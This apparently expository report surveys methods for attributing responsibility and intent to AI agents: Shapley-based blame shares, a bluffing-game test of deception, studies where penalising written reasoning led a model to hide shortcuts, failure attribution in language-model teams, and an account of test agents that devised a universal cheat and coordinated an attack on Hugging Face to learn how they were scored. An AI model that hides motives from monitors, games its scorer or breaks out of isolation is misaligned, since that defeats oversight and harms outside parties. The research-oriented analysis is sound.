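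For the firing squad, the causal shares match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, and the strategic shares match their degrees of blame. For votes, the two approaches give different results. When a committee of 11 votes 7 to 4, two members of the majority would have to switch to reverse the result, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of the seven 1/2. The causal share should be 1/7, since seven members in identical positions divide a total of 1 (the paper prints 1/4, which doesn't fit its own definition). The degree of responsibility measures how close each voter came to being decisive, while the Shapley share also shrinks as more people hold the same position.

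### Why better brakes can mean more blame

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on the Shapley value tend to blame the agents that contribute most. For example, when Mu and Najib used the Shapley value to score the two cars at the snowy junction, the car that was better able to stop got 0.64 and the other got 0.24.

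It can be right to expect more of an agent that could have done more, but doing so can also reward a maker for fitting worse brakes. Suppose the first car's maker had fitted brakes as poor as the second car's, so that each car would fail to stop with probability 0.6. Each car's responsibility would then be 0.32, which halves the first car's share and raises the second's by a third, even though the road would be more dangerous. An authority could avoid this by calculating the shares as if each car had the brakes it should have had.

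Qi and colleagues apply a standard of this kind to beliefs. They consider an AI system that decides a case when it is confident and otherwise refers it to a person. If the system refers the case and the person gets it wrong, they hold the person responsible. If the system decides the case itself and gets it wrong, they hold the system and whoever designed its referral rule responsible. This applies even if the person would have made the same mistake, because the system should always have allowed for the possibility that a person would do better. On this view, responsibility does not require that a different choice would have changed the outcome.

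An older objection to dividing blame holds that a group can be to blame even when there is no correct way to split the blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some collective acts to a stew, whose flavor comes from the combination of ingredients and not from adding up what each contributes.

### The cost of computing shares

Baier and colleagues prove that the time needed to check whether a given group is responsible grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. Calculating each agent's share of responsibility takes much more computation, because the standard formula includes every group the agent could join. Mu and Najib's algorithm goes through these groups one by one and, for each, works out how the remaining agents could best have prevented the outcome. It needs little memory, but with 20 agents there are 524,288 groups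 for each agent to join, and with 100 there are more than 10^29.

When agents are interchangeable, as the fishermen are, the calculation is short because only the size of the group matters. In other cases, an analyst can estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the group. The analyst still has to know what each sampled group could have achieved and, under Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, its cost of coordinating.

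## Whether a bluffing agent intends to deceive

The measures that divide blame within a group depend on what each agent could have prevented, not on what the agent was trying to do. Yet most people judge a deliberate lie more harshly than an honest mistake that does the same damage. Applying that distinction to software requires a test of intention that does not rely on the program's own account.

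*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies such a test to a small bluffing game. It takes its definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper by Ward and three others.

### A weak agent that acts strong

The game has two agents, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. The target sees this move and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The table gives the signaller's payoffs.

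| | Target does not attack | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signaller defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong signaller retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak signaller defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak signaller retreats | 3 | 1 |

An honest signaller would defend when strong and retreat when weak. The target would then do best to attack whenever it saw a retreat. A weak signaller would therefore get 1 by retreating but could get 2 by defending, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

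In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues describe, the signaller always defends, whether it is strong or weak, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The target therefore learns nothing from the signaller's move. The signaller is still 90% likely to be strong, so the target does best not to attack. On average the signaller gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 and the target gets 0.9. With an honest signaller, they would get 2.8 and 1, so the signaller gains 0.1 from bluffing and the target loses 0.1.

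### Would it still have done it?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposed a causal test of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. To apply the test, we fix the outcome at the value the action gave it and check whether some alternative action is then at least as good for the agent.

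If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would have no reason to bluff. When the target might attack, the signaller therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.

The test separates intended effects from side effects, even when the agent foresees both. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

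The law can be stricter than the formal test, which covers only direct intent. Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it may not want the passengers to die, but their deaths are almost certain. Lawyers call this indirect intent. The test may therefore clear an agent of intent even when a court would hold a person liable for the same act.

Some actions have several sufficient reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man, Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one alone. If we tested one death at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither, because he would still plant the bomb if one of the two were certain to die anyway. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if all of them were guaranteed.

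The answer can also depend on how the analyst divides events into variables, as it did for the causes of a crash. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death.

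Ward and colleagues found another fault in the 2018 definition, which counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. Suppose a program shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. Some viewers fall asleep with the app running, which is even better for the program, although it can't make them fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome in the situations where guaranteeing it would remove the agent's reason for choosing its policy. The program therefore intends people to watch only in situations where its choice of video affects whether they do. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, an agent's decision is always an actual cause of whatever the agent intentionally brings about, at least in the agent's own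 model of the world.

Under this refinement, when we compare the signaller's policy in the bluffing game with the honest one, only a weak signaller intends to prevent an attack, because a strong signaller would defend in any case.

### The parts of deception

In ordinary terms, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Sahbane and colleagues turn this into three conditions: the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the signaller does not hold that belief. The weak signaller meets the first condition because it defends in order to stop the attack.

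They also define belief by behavior. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would had it observed that the statement is true, and would act differently had it observed that the statement is false. The target holds back, as it would if it saw that the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

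The formal condition on intention concerns the target's decision, whereas the ordinary notion concerns its belief. The difference doesn't matter here, because a retreat would have revealed the agent's weakness and provoked an attack. The bluff keeps the target from finding out the truth, although it doesn't make the target any more confident than it was at the start.

A weak signaller defends, and would also have defended if it were strong. Because its type makes no difference to its behavior, it counts as believing neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it has observed which it is. This is enough for deception, because the definition requires only that the signaller not believe the false statement. (The paper prints that the signaller does not believe it is weak, but the definition calls for "strong".) "Belief" here is clearly narrower than its ordinary meaning.

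Causing a false belief is not enough for deception. The game has a second equilibrium, which the paper does not discuss, where both types retreat and the target attacks only a signaller that defends. The target is as wrong about a weak signaller here as in the first equilibrium. But a weak signaller prefers to retreat and would do so even if it were safe from attack, so it does not deceive the target under the refined test of intention.

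Sahbane and colleagues also tried to train signallers not to deceive. One method removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. The other, called shielding, checks each new policy and rejects any that it finds deceptive. Both led to the honest policy in the bluffing game. In a second game, the signaller earns points only by helping the target guess a number, but occasionally gains more by misleading it. Without influence on the target, the signaller had nothing to learn from, whereas shielding led to the best honest policy. However, shielding checks every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games. The experiments also kept the target's policy fixed.

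### Having an incentive and being an agent

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies a related question that we can often answer before an agent acts, which is whether controlling a variable is a means to the agent's goal. If it is, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. Suppose the variable responded as if an agent following its best policy had chosen a different action, while everything else responded to its real choice. The agent has the incentive if this would change its payoff.

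Such an incentive is possible only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's payoff. Bob's decision affects Alice's car, but no arrow runs from the car to his payoff, so he has no incentive to control what happens to it. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of path.

An agent can have an incentive to control a decision without intending to influence it. With the target's policy fixed, a strong signaller that defends gets 3. If the target responded as though the signaller had retreated, it would attack, and the signaller would get 1. The strong signaller therefore has an incentive to control the target's decision, although it would have defended anyway.

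Everitt and colleagues apply their criterion to a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. A causal path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the program may benefit from making those opinions more extreme and therefore easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the program for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user instead, which removes the path through the user's opinions.

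*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the diagram alone cannot establish that this works. If the developers train the user model on people whose opinions the program has already influenced, the way opinions change affects the model's predictions and, through them, the program's policy. Everitt and colleagues had themselves warned that the model must predict what the original user would click. An auditor would therefore have to check both the program's reward and how the developers built the user model.

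Kenton and colleagues mainly study how to test whether something is an agent, meaning that it would choose differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, with a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right gives it a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse learns that someone has moved the cheese so that it is usually on the left, it will choose left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly will not change if the pipe gets wider.

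A thermostat is harder to classify. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known the heater would do this, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a program that learned by trial and error and no longer learns is usually not an agent by itself, but the process that trained it is.

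If developers stop training the bluffing signaller once it has learned to defend, it will keep defending even when the target can no longer attack, so by the behavioral test the finished program intends nothing. The training process does adapt, because without attacks it would have produced an honest signaller. Someone investigating the bluff should therefore look at the training and at the people who chose its rewards.

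The algorithm that Kenton and colleagues propose wrongly classifies a person and a robot as one agent when they have the same objective.

### Trying the test on trained systems

Ward and colleagues applied their behavioral test to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the far right, so collecting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places changed its route, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

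Researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, now long obsolete. They told the model to make a user say "banana", and it gave hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. According to the test, the model intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another conversation shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the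 explosive was named, in which case it may have intended to teach the user after all.

The added sentence was meant to secure one outcome, but it also gave the model new information. Any test that secures an outcome by telling a language model about it has the same problem. Tran and Yu avoided it in their work on pricing agents by changing a competitor's actual price in a copy of the market. An authority could test for intention in a similar way, by holding the competitor's price high in the copy, letting the agent learn that this price will not react, and seeing whether the agent starts to undercut it. If the agent does, that is evidence that it had kept its own price high to keep the competitor's high.

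### Intentions without beliefs

A common objection is that such tests attribute beliefs and intentions to systems that may have neither. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against using words like "believes" and "intends" for AI systems. They reply that their behavioral definition gives these words a precise meaning, testable without looking inside the system. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed.

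They also prove that this version agrees with the one based on the agent's beliefs and goals if the agent finds the best policy after every possible change and switches only when that benefits it. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting this assumption for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet it.

The reply is convincing if the goal is to learn what would make an agent stop bluffing, because the test measures that. It is less convincing if a law requires a guilty state of mind. The explosives example also shows that beliefs are hard to leave out, since we had to ask what the model thought the instructions were to interpret its change of behavior.

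### Whether written reasoning reveals the motive

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to show their motives more directly. In one version of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had, so its reasoning and behavior pointed to the same intention.

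A model's written reasoning and its actions do not always agree. Several of the pricing models that Tran and Yu tested wrote about retaliation but never retaliated. A model can also act in a way that its reasoning doesn't mention, and training can make this more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

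According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

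In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the decline, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

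Even without such a penalty, a model may be able to keep a motive out of its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, scored higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for suggesting a motive than for ruling one out. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so an investigator could have found many of them by reading its reasoning. To test a suspected motive, the investigator can guarantee the outcome the agent is thought to want in a copy of the situation and see whether the agent still acts as before. If the reasoning mentions no motive, how much that counts in the agent's favor depends on how its developer trained it.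 The investigator would need the training records to find out whether the developer had ever penalized the model for what it wrote.

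## Which agent and which step made a team of language models fail

When every agent in a team was trying to find the right answer and the team still got it wrong, the agents' motives explain little. The investigator then has to use the message log to find which agent made the mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) named this problem failure attribution and introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of language models.

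### A team that got a puzzle wrong

One run in the dataset begins with a question about Unlambda, a hard-to-read programming language. The user supplies a line of code and asks which missing character would make it print "For penguins". The correct answer is a backtick, which Unlambda uses to apply functions. Three agents work on the question. Orchestrator divides up the task and gives instructions, WebSurfer looks things up online, and Assistant turns the findings into an answer. After 15 steps, the team gives the wrong answer, "k".

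Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, trace the failure through three of the steps:

- At step 8, WebSurfer searches for the meaning of the symbols in the code and returns incomplete definitions.
- At step 9, Orchestrator reports progress and moves on without checking them.
- At step 12, Assistant makes up the missing details and suggests adding "k".

The labels in Who&When record the decisive error, which they give here as Assistant's message at step 12. A decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the team succeed. To find it, we imagine replacing each mistake with the right action and continuing the run from there to see whether the team succeeds. This applies the but-for test to one step at a time and selects the earliest step that passes.

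The label is open to question. If WebSurfer had returned complete definitions at step 8, Assistant would have had nothing to make up, and the team might well have found the backtick. Step 8 would then be the decisive error, because it came first. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not enough, although in their appendix they give the effect of correcting step 8 as zero. They did not rerun the team to test this.

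An example in *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt. A user asks how much money, according to Wikipedia, someone could earn by collecting bottles. A recycling expert tries several times to find the price per bottle and fails. A validation expert then uses an assumed price, which Xia and colleagues call the decisive error. But if the recycling expert should have found the price, its failure was an earlier error. The validation expert's assumption is the first error only if a competent search could also have failed.

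Which agent and step are blamed therefore depends on what counts as correcting a step. Xia and colleagues' formal definition replaces the agent's action with the ideal one. Taken literally, this could make the first agent to act responsible for almost any failure, since it could have stated the right answer. An annotator needs a standard for what each agent should have done in its role, much as Kacianka's account of responsibility requires a prior commitment.

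### The labels and the first results

Who&When contains 184 logs from 127 teams of language models. A program assembled 126 of the teams, and each has one log of 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. These logs average 52 steps, and the longest has 130. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions for testing general-purpose assistants.

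Three human experts labelled the logs over several rounds until they agreed. The guidelines required them to name one agent and one step for each log, even if several agents had made mistakes. Xia and colleagues note that this kind of labelling is laborious and that labellers often disagree.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to name the agent and the step that caused each failure. They tried showing the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported an error, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. These figures are averages over both parts of the dataset, and over runs with and without telling the model the correct answer to the task. Averaged the same way, random guesses would have found the right step about 12% of the time.

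### Drawing a diagram before naming a culprit

In February 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, published a method called CHIEF, in which a language model organises the log before it names anyone. The method has four stages:

1. The model splits the run into subtasks and notes what each agent saw, thought, did and produced.
2. It draws arrows between subtasks, agents and steps to show what depends on what, for example where one step uses another's output.
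3. It writes down what a correct result for each subtask would look like. Working backward from the end of the run, it looks for subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.
4. For each suspect, it asks whether the mistake began there or came from an earlier step, and it discounts mistakes that the team later put right.

The last stage also distinguishes agents that give bad instructions from agents that carry out good instructions badly. In one run, the searching agent finds that the version the planner asked about is out of date and supplies a link to the newer one, but the planner keeps asking about the old version, so CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner. In another run, the planner asks for a place with self-service printing that is open 24 hours. The searching agent ignores the self-service condition, even after the planner repeats it, so CHIEF attributes the failure to the searching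 agent.

DCFA also has a model draw a graph of which steps depend on which, but then adds imagined corrections. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that the two groups reported on all 184 logs. FAMAS is an older method that runs the same task many times and compares the runs statistically.

| Method | Correct answer supplied | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs |
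|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | makes no difference | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| CHIEF | yes | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF | no | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | yes | not reported | 53.2 | not reported | 22.4 |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | yes | not reported | 47.6 | not reported | 24.1 |
| FAMAS | yes | 55.6 | 23.8 | 62.1 | 41.4 |

Averaged in the same way as the 2025 results, CHIEF names the right agent 74% of the time and the right step 39% of the time. These are large improvements on 53.5% and 14.2%, but CHIEF still misses the step in most logs. The row without the correct answer is more realistic, because someone investigating a real failure may not know what the right outcome would have been. CHIEF could also look up worked solutions to similar questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, which an investigator may not have.

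Better models explain only part of the gain. In the tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 found the right step in 16% of the short logs and 3% of the Magentic-One logs when it read the whole log at once. The diagram is not enough by itself either. With only the first two stages, CHIEF found the right step in 25% of the short logs and 19% of the Magentic-One logs, and on the latter it named the right agent less often than a model that read the log without a diagram. The models in these studies are no longer among the leading ones, so current models may do better.

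Xia and colleagues' results don't belong in the table because they trained their judge on half of the logs and tested it on only 40%. In their method, AgentLocate, a model names a culprit, reviews its own answer under three different sets of instructions, and is then trained on the reviews. Without being given the correct answers, it found the right step in at best 37.5% of the Magentic-One test logs. The percentages fit a test set of 24 such logs, so 37.5% would be nine logs.

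### A judge can only guess what a correction would do

None of the three log-reading methods reruns the system with a change. Calling an error decisive is a claim about what would have happened without it, so the judge has to guess whether that claim is true.

DCFA shows how hard it is to judge a correction by editing the log instead of rerunning the agents. A model first writes a corrected version of the log. To score step 12, it joins the corrected steps 1 to 12 to the original steps 13 to 15 and predicts how the run would end. It then does the same with only steps 1 to 11 corrected. The score is how much the predicted outcome improves when step 12 is also corrected. However, the original later messages were replies to the uncorrected ones. If WebSurfer had supplied complete definitions at step 8, Assistant would probably have written something else at step 12, but its made-up details stay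 in the log until step 12 is corrected. This probably shifts blame toward late steps.

The imagined corrections also added little, raising DCFA's accuracy from about 30% to 33% while increasing the time per log from about half a minute to five minutes. Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method "causal-inspired" and do not claim it is formal causal inference. They want people to use it for diagnosis, with human oversight, not as "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability".

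A judge may also blame the agent whose work first reveals an error instead of the agent that made it. Xia and colleagues found that when judges blamed the wrong agent, it was usually one that verifies results or retrieves information. They suggest that this is because earlier mistakes often first become visible in those agents' work. But these agents also make many of the decisive errors, so a judge that had only learned which agents are usually at fault would show the same pattern.

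### Rerunning the system from one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests the counterfactual by running the agent again. In its example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because it only carried out the agent's earlier decision.

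The method treats the run as a structural causal model. At each step, the variables are the information available to the agent, the action it chose and what its tools returned. The agent's policy, here a language model with an element of chance, determines the action from the information. A scoring rule then determines whether the outcome was bad. The analysis goes as follows:

1. Pick a step and keep everything before it exactly as it was.
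2. Let the same model choose again from the same information.
3. Let the agent carry on from its new choice to the end.
4. Repeat this many times and record how often the outcome is bad.
5. Compare that rate with the original run and calculate the margin of error.
6. Do the same for every other step.

The tool offers five interventions. An analyst can have the agent choose again, force a particular action, replace what a tool call returned, edit the earlier messages, or switch to another model from some step onward.

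### An invented example with two checkers

The figures in this example are invented. A company has two agents that check each invoice without seeing each other's verdict, and a third that pays if both approve. Both checkers approve a fraudulent invoice, so the third agent pays it. The first checker would approve it 40% of the time and the second 50% of the time if shown the same invoice again. The table shows what happens when we rerun the system from each step.

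| Rerun from | Fraudulent invoice paid | Fall from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 80 points |
| Second check | 50% | 50 points |
| Payment | 100% | 0 points |

The size of the fall doesn't identify the cause. Rerunning from the first check also repeats the second, so the 80 points include the effect of both. Even rerunning from a step with no influence, such as filing the invoice before anyone checks it, would produce the same fall. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. Here that is the second check, because the system was certain to pay after it.

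Who&When's rule would pick the first check because it was the earlier of two approvals whose correction would have stopped the payment. Both approvals are but-for causes, but the two rules pick different ones, so an investigator who asks for "the step that caused the failure" will get an answer that depends on the tool.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame among the steps. We hold some steps fixed as they happened and let the agents redo the others. The company pays the invoice 20% of the time if we hold neither approval, 50% if we hold only the first, 40% if we hold only the second, and 100% if we hold both. Holding the first approval adds 30 percentage points if the second is not held and 60 if it is, an average of 45. Holding the second adds 20 or 50, an average of 35. The shares add up to 80 points, the difference between the original run and a completely fresh one.

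Shah checked the calculation on an artificial case in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step almost nothing. The total was 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91.

The analyst must still choose carefully which steps to include. If we also treat the payment as a step that we can hold, the money goes out whatever the checkers decide. The paying agent then gets 45 points and the checkers only 20 and 15, although the paying agent just followed its rule. Shah warns against this mistake in the refund example. We would not have found it with the artificial test, which has no step that carries out a decision.

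### Mistakes that a rerun misses

Letting the same model choose again reveals only mistakes that it makes some of the time. Suppose a flaw in the second checker's instructions makes it approve every invoice from this supplier. Rerunning from its step then changes nothing, so the latest step where rerunning makes a difference is the first check. An agent therefore gets less blame when it makes a mistake more consistently. Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected this fault in the case of the determined assassin.

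An analyst could expose the faulty checker by forcing it to reject the invoice or by replacing it with another model. But forcing an action requires the analyst to decide what the right action would have been, which is also the problem with the definition of a decisive error.

A small number of reruns also gives an imprecise estimate of the failure rate. If 5 out of 10 reruns end badly, the true rate could be from about 24% to 76%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Rerunning a 52-step log 100 times from each step would take 5,200 partial runs. An analyst who does fewer reruns may miss a small effect at a late step, and Shah's rule will then pick an earlier step.

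FAMAS gives some idea of how much running a system repeatedly helps and how much computation it takes, although it compares whole runs and doesn't change a chosen step. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, it used about 432,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) for each Magentic-One log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. It found the right step in 24 of the 58 logs, while CHIEF found it in 17. On the short logs, CHIEF was far more accurate and used fewer tokens.

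Some systems can't be rerun. The method needs the exact information the agent had at each step, and companies that host language models can't guarantee the same reply to the same input, even with the randomness setting at zero. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. Tools are a greater obstacle, because replaying a refund step a hundred times could issue a hundred real refunds. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out those that affect the outside world.

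Xia and colleagues also note that changing one step in a team's run alters the later instructions, the tool results and the agents' coordination, so the apparent culprit may differ between reruns. Shah reports how often each outcome occurs, which shows this variation but does not remove it. Shah's method also models the run of a single agent, and Shah did not test it on a team or on Who&When.

Even a perfect rerun might not score well on Who&When, because the labels record what people thought a correction would have done. A rerun that proved the annotators wrong would count as an error. For the Unlambda puzzle, the useful experiment would be to insert complete definitions at step 8 and let the team continue. If the team then usually answered "backtick", the label would be wrong, and a judge that agreed with it would have received credit for a wrong answer.

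### When several mistakes combine

A label that names only one culprit leaves out the second checker, although the payment needed both approvals. This may not matter much to a developer, since fixing the first checker would have prevented the payment. It matters more if the two checkers come from different companies and someone has to cover the loss.

With other combinations of mistakes, no step fits the definition. Suppose a team has to calculate a city's population density. One agent copies the wrong population, and another uses the wrong area. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong answer, so neither is decisive. This is like the car that could miss the tree only if the driver steered and the system braked. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two mistakes together would be the cause, but Who&When has no label for a joint cause.

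Xia and colleagues define a decisive error only for runs in which a single correction could have prevented the failure. Wang, Wang and colleagues extend the definition to other runs by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Under this extended definition, correcting the decisive step would not necessarily have prevented the failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether CHIEF works when a failure builds up from many small mistakes.

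One of the prompts that Xia and colleagues use instructs the judge model to "decide one single agent in your mind" if no agent made an obvious mistake. The model will then name a culprit even when the log doesn't support one. For accountability, a judge should be able to name several agents, or none.

### Teams whose members want different things

The agents in Who&When share a goal, so everyone can agree on what counts as failure. But when a bad batch gets through in the inspection game, the buyer's agent has failed while the supplier's agent has done well by its own objective. Correcting the supplier's agent's action would mean replacing a choice that served its owner with one that didn't. An investigator would need a standard from outside the game, such as the contract between the two companies, to call the original choice an error.

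A rerun also keeps every agent's policy fixed, which makes it a post-policy intervention. It can show whether this batch would have been stopped if the buyer had inspected it, but not how often the supplier would cut corners once it knew the buyer inspects more often. This limitation matters less for a team with a shared goal, because its members have no reason to exploit a correction.

Agents with opposed interests may also have reasons to hide what they did. A judge that reads the log relies on what the agents wrote, and an agent could write a convincing excuse for its own mistake or draw attention to another agent's. None of these studies tests a judge against this kind of deception. Xia and colleagues instead took tools designed to trace false answers to planted documents and used them on ordinary failures. The tools named the right agent less than 34% of the time, compared with 69% for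 AgentLocate on the same logs. Xia and colleagues explain that attacks leave traces that ordinary mistakes do not, so a method that works on one kind of failure may not work on the other.

Persuasive writing has less influence on an investigator who reruns the system, because the investigator measures what the agents do. But the rerun has to start from an accurate record of what each agent knew, so an agent that can falsify the records can spoil it. An agent that recognised the rerun as an investigation could also behave better than it did the first time, and the investigator would then conclude that its original action had been bad luck.

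## Tracing causes among 1,200 agents in the attack on Hugging Face

The logs in Who&When are short enough for people to label by hand. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to work through, many of them millions of tokens long.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, gave each its own task and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. They obtained private data and four private code repositories. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

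### How the investigators worked

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside account, came out the same day. Its investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company had agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed.

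OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to match them to the agents that had written them. They succeeded for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack messages. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and this time the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to the agents that had written them.

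Even the larger set leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, so it can show how agents behaved on the board but not how they differed from the agents left out.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand. OpenAI provided the computing for this analysis, worth about $400,000, for free but did not pay for the investigation. It could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

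### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they developed a universal cheat within four hours by working out how ExploitGym generates its correct answers. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they tried to find out how the scoring worked. METR concludes that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn this, rather than to steal answers.

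An AI analyst read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled their motives. It labelled 97 as wanting the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

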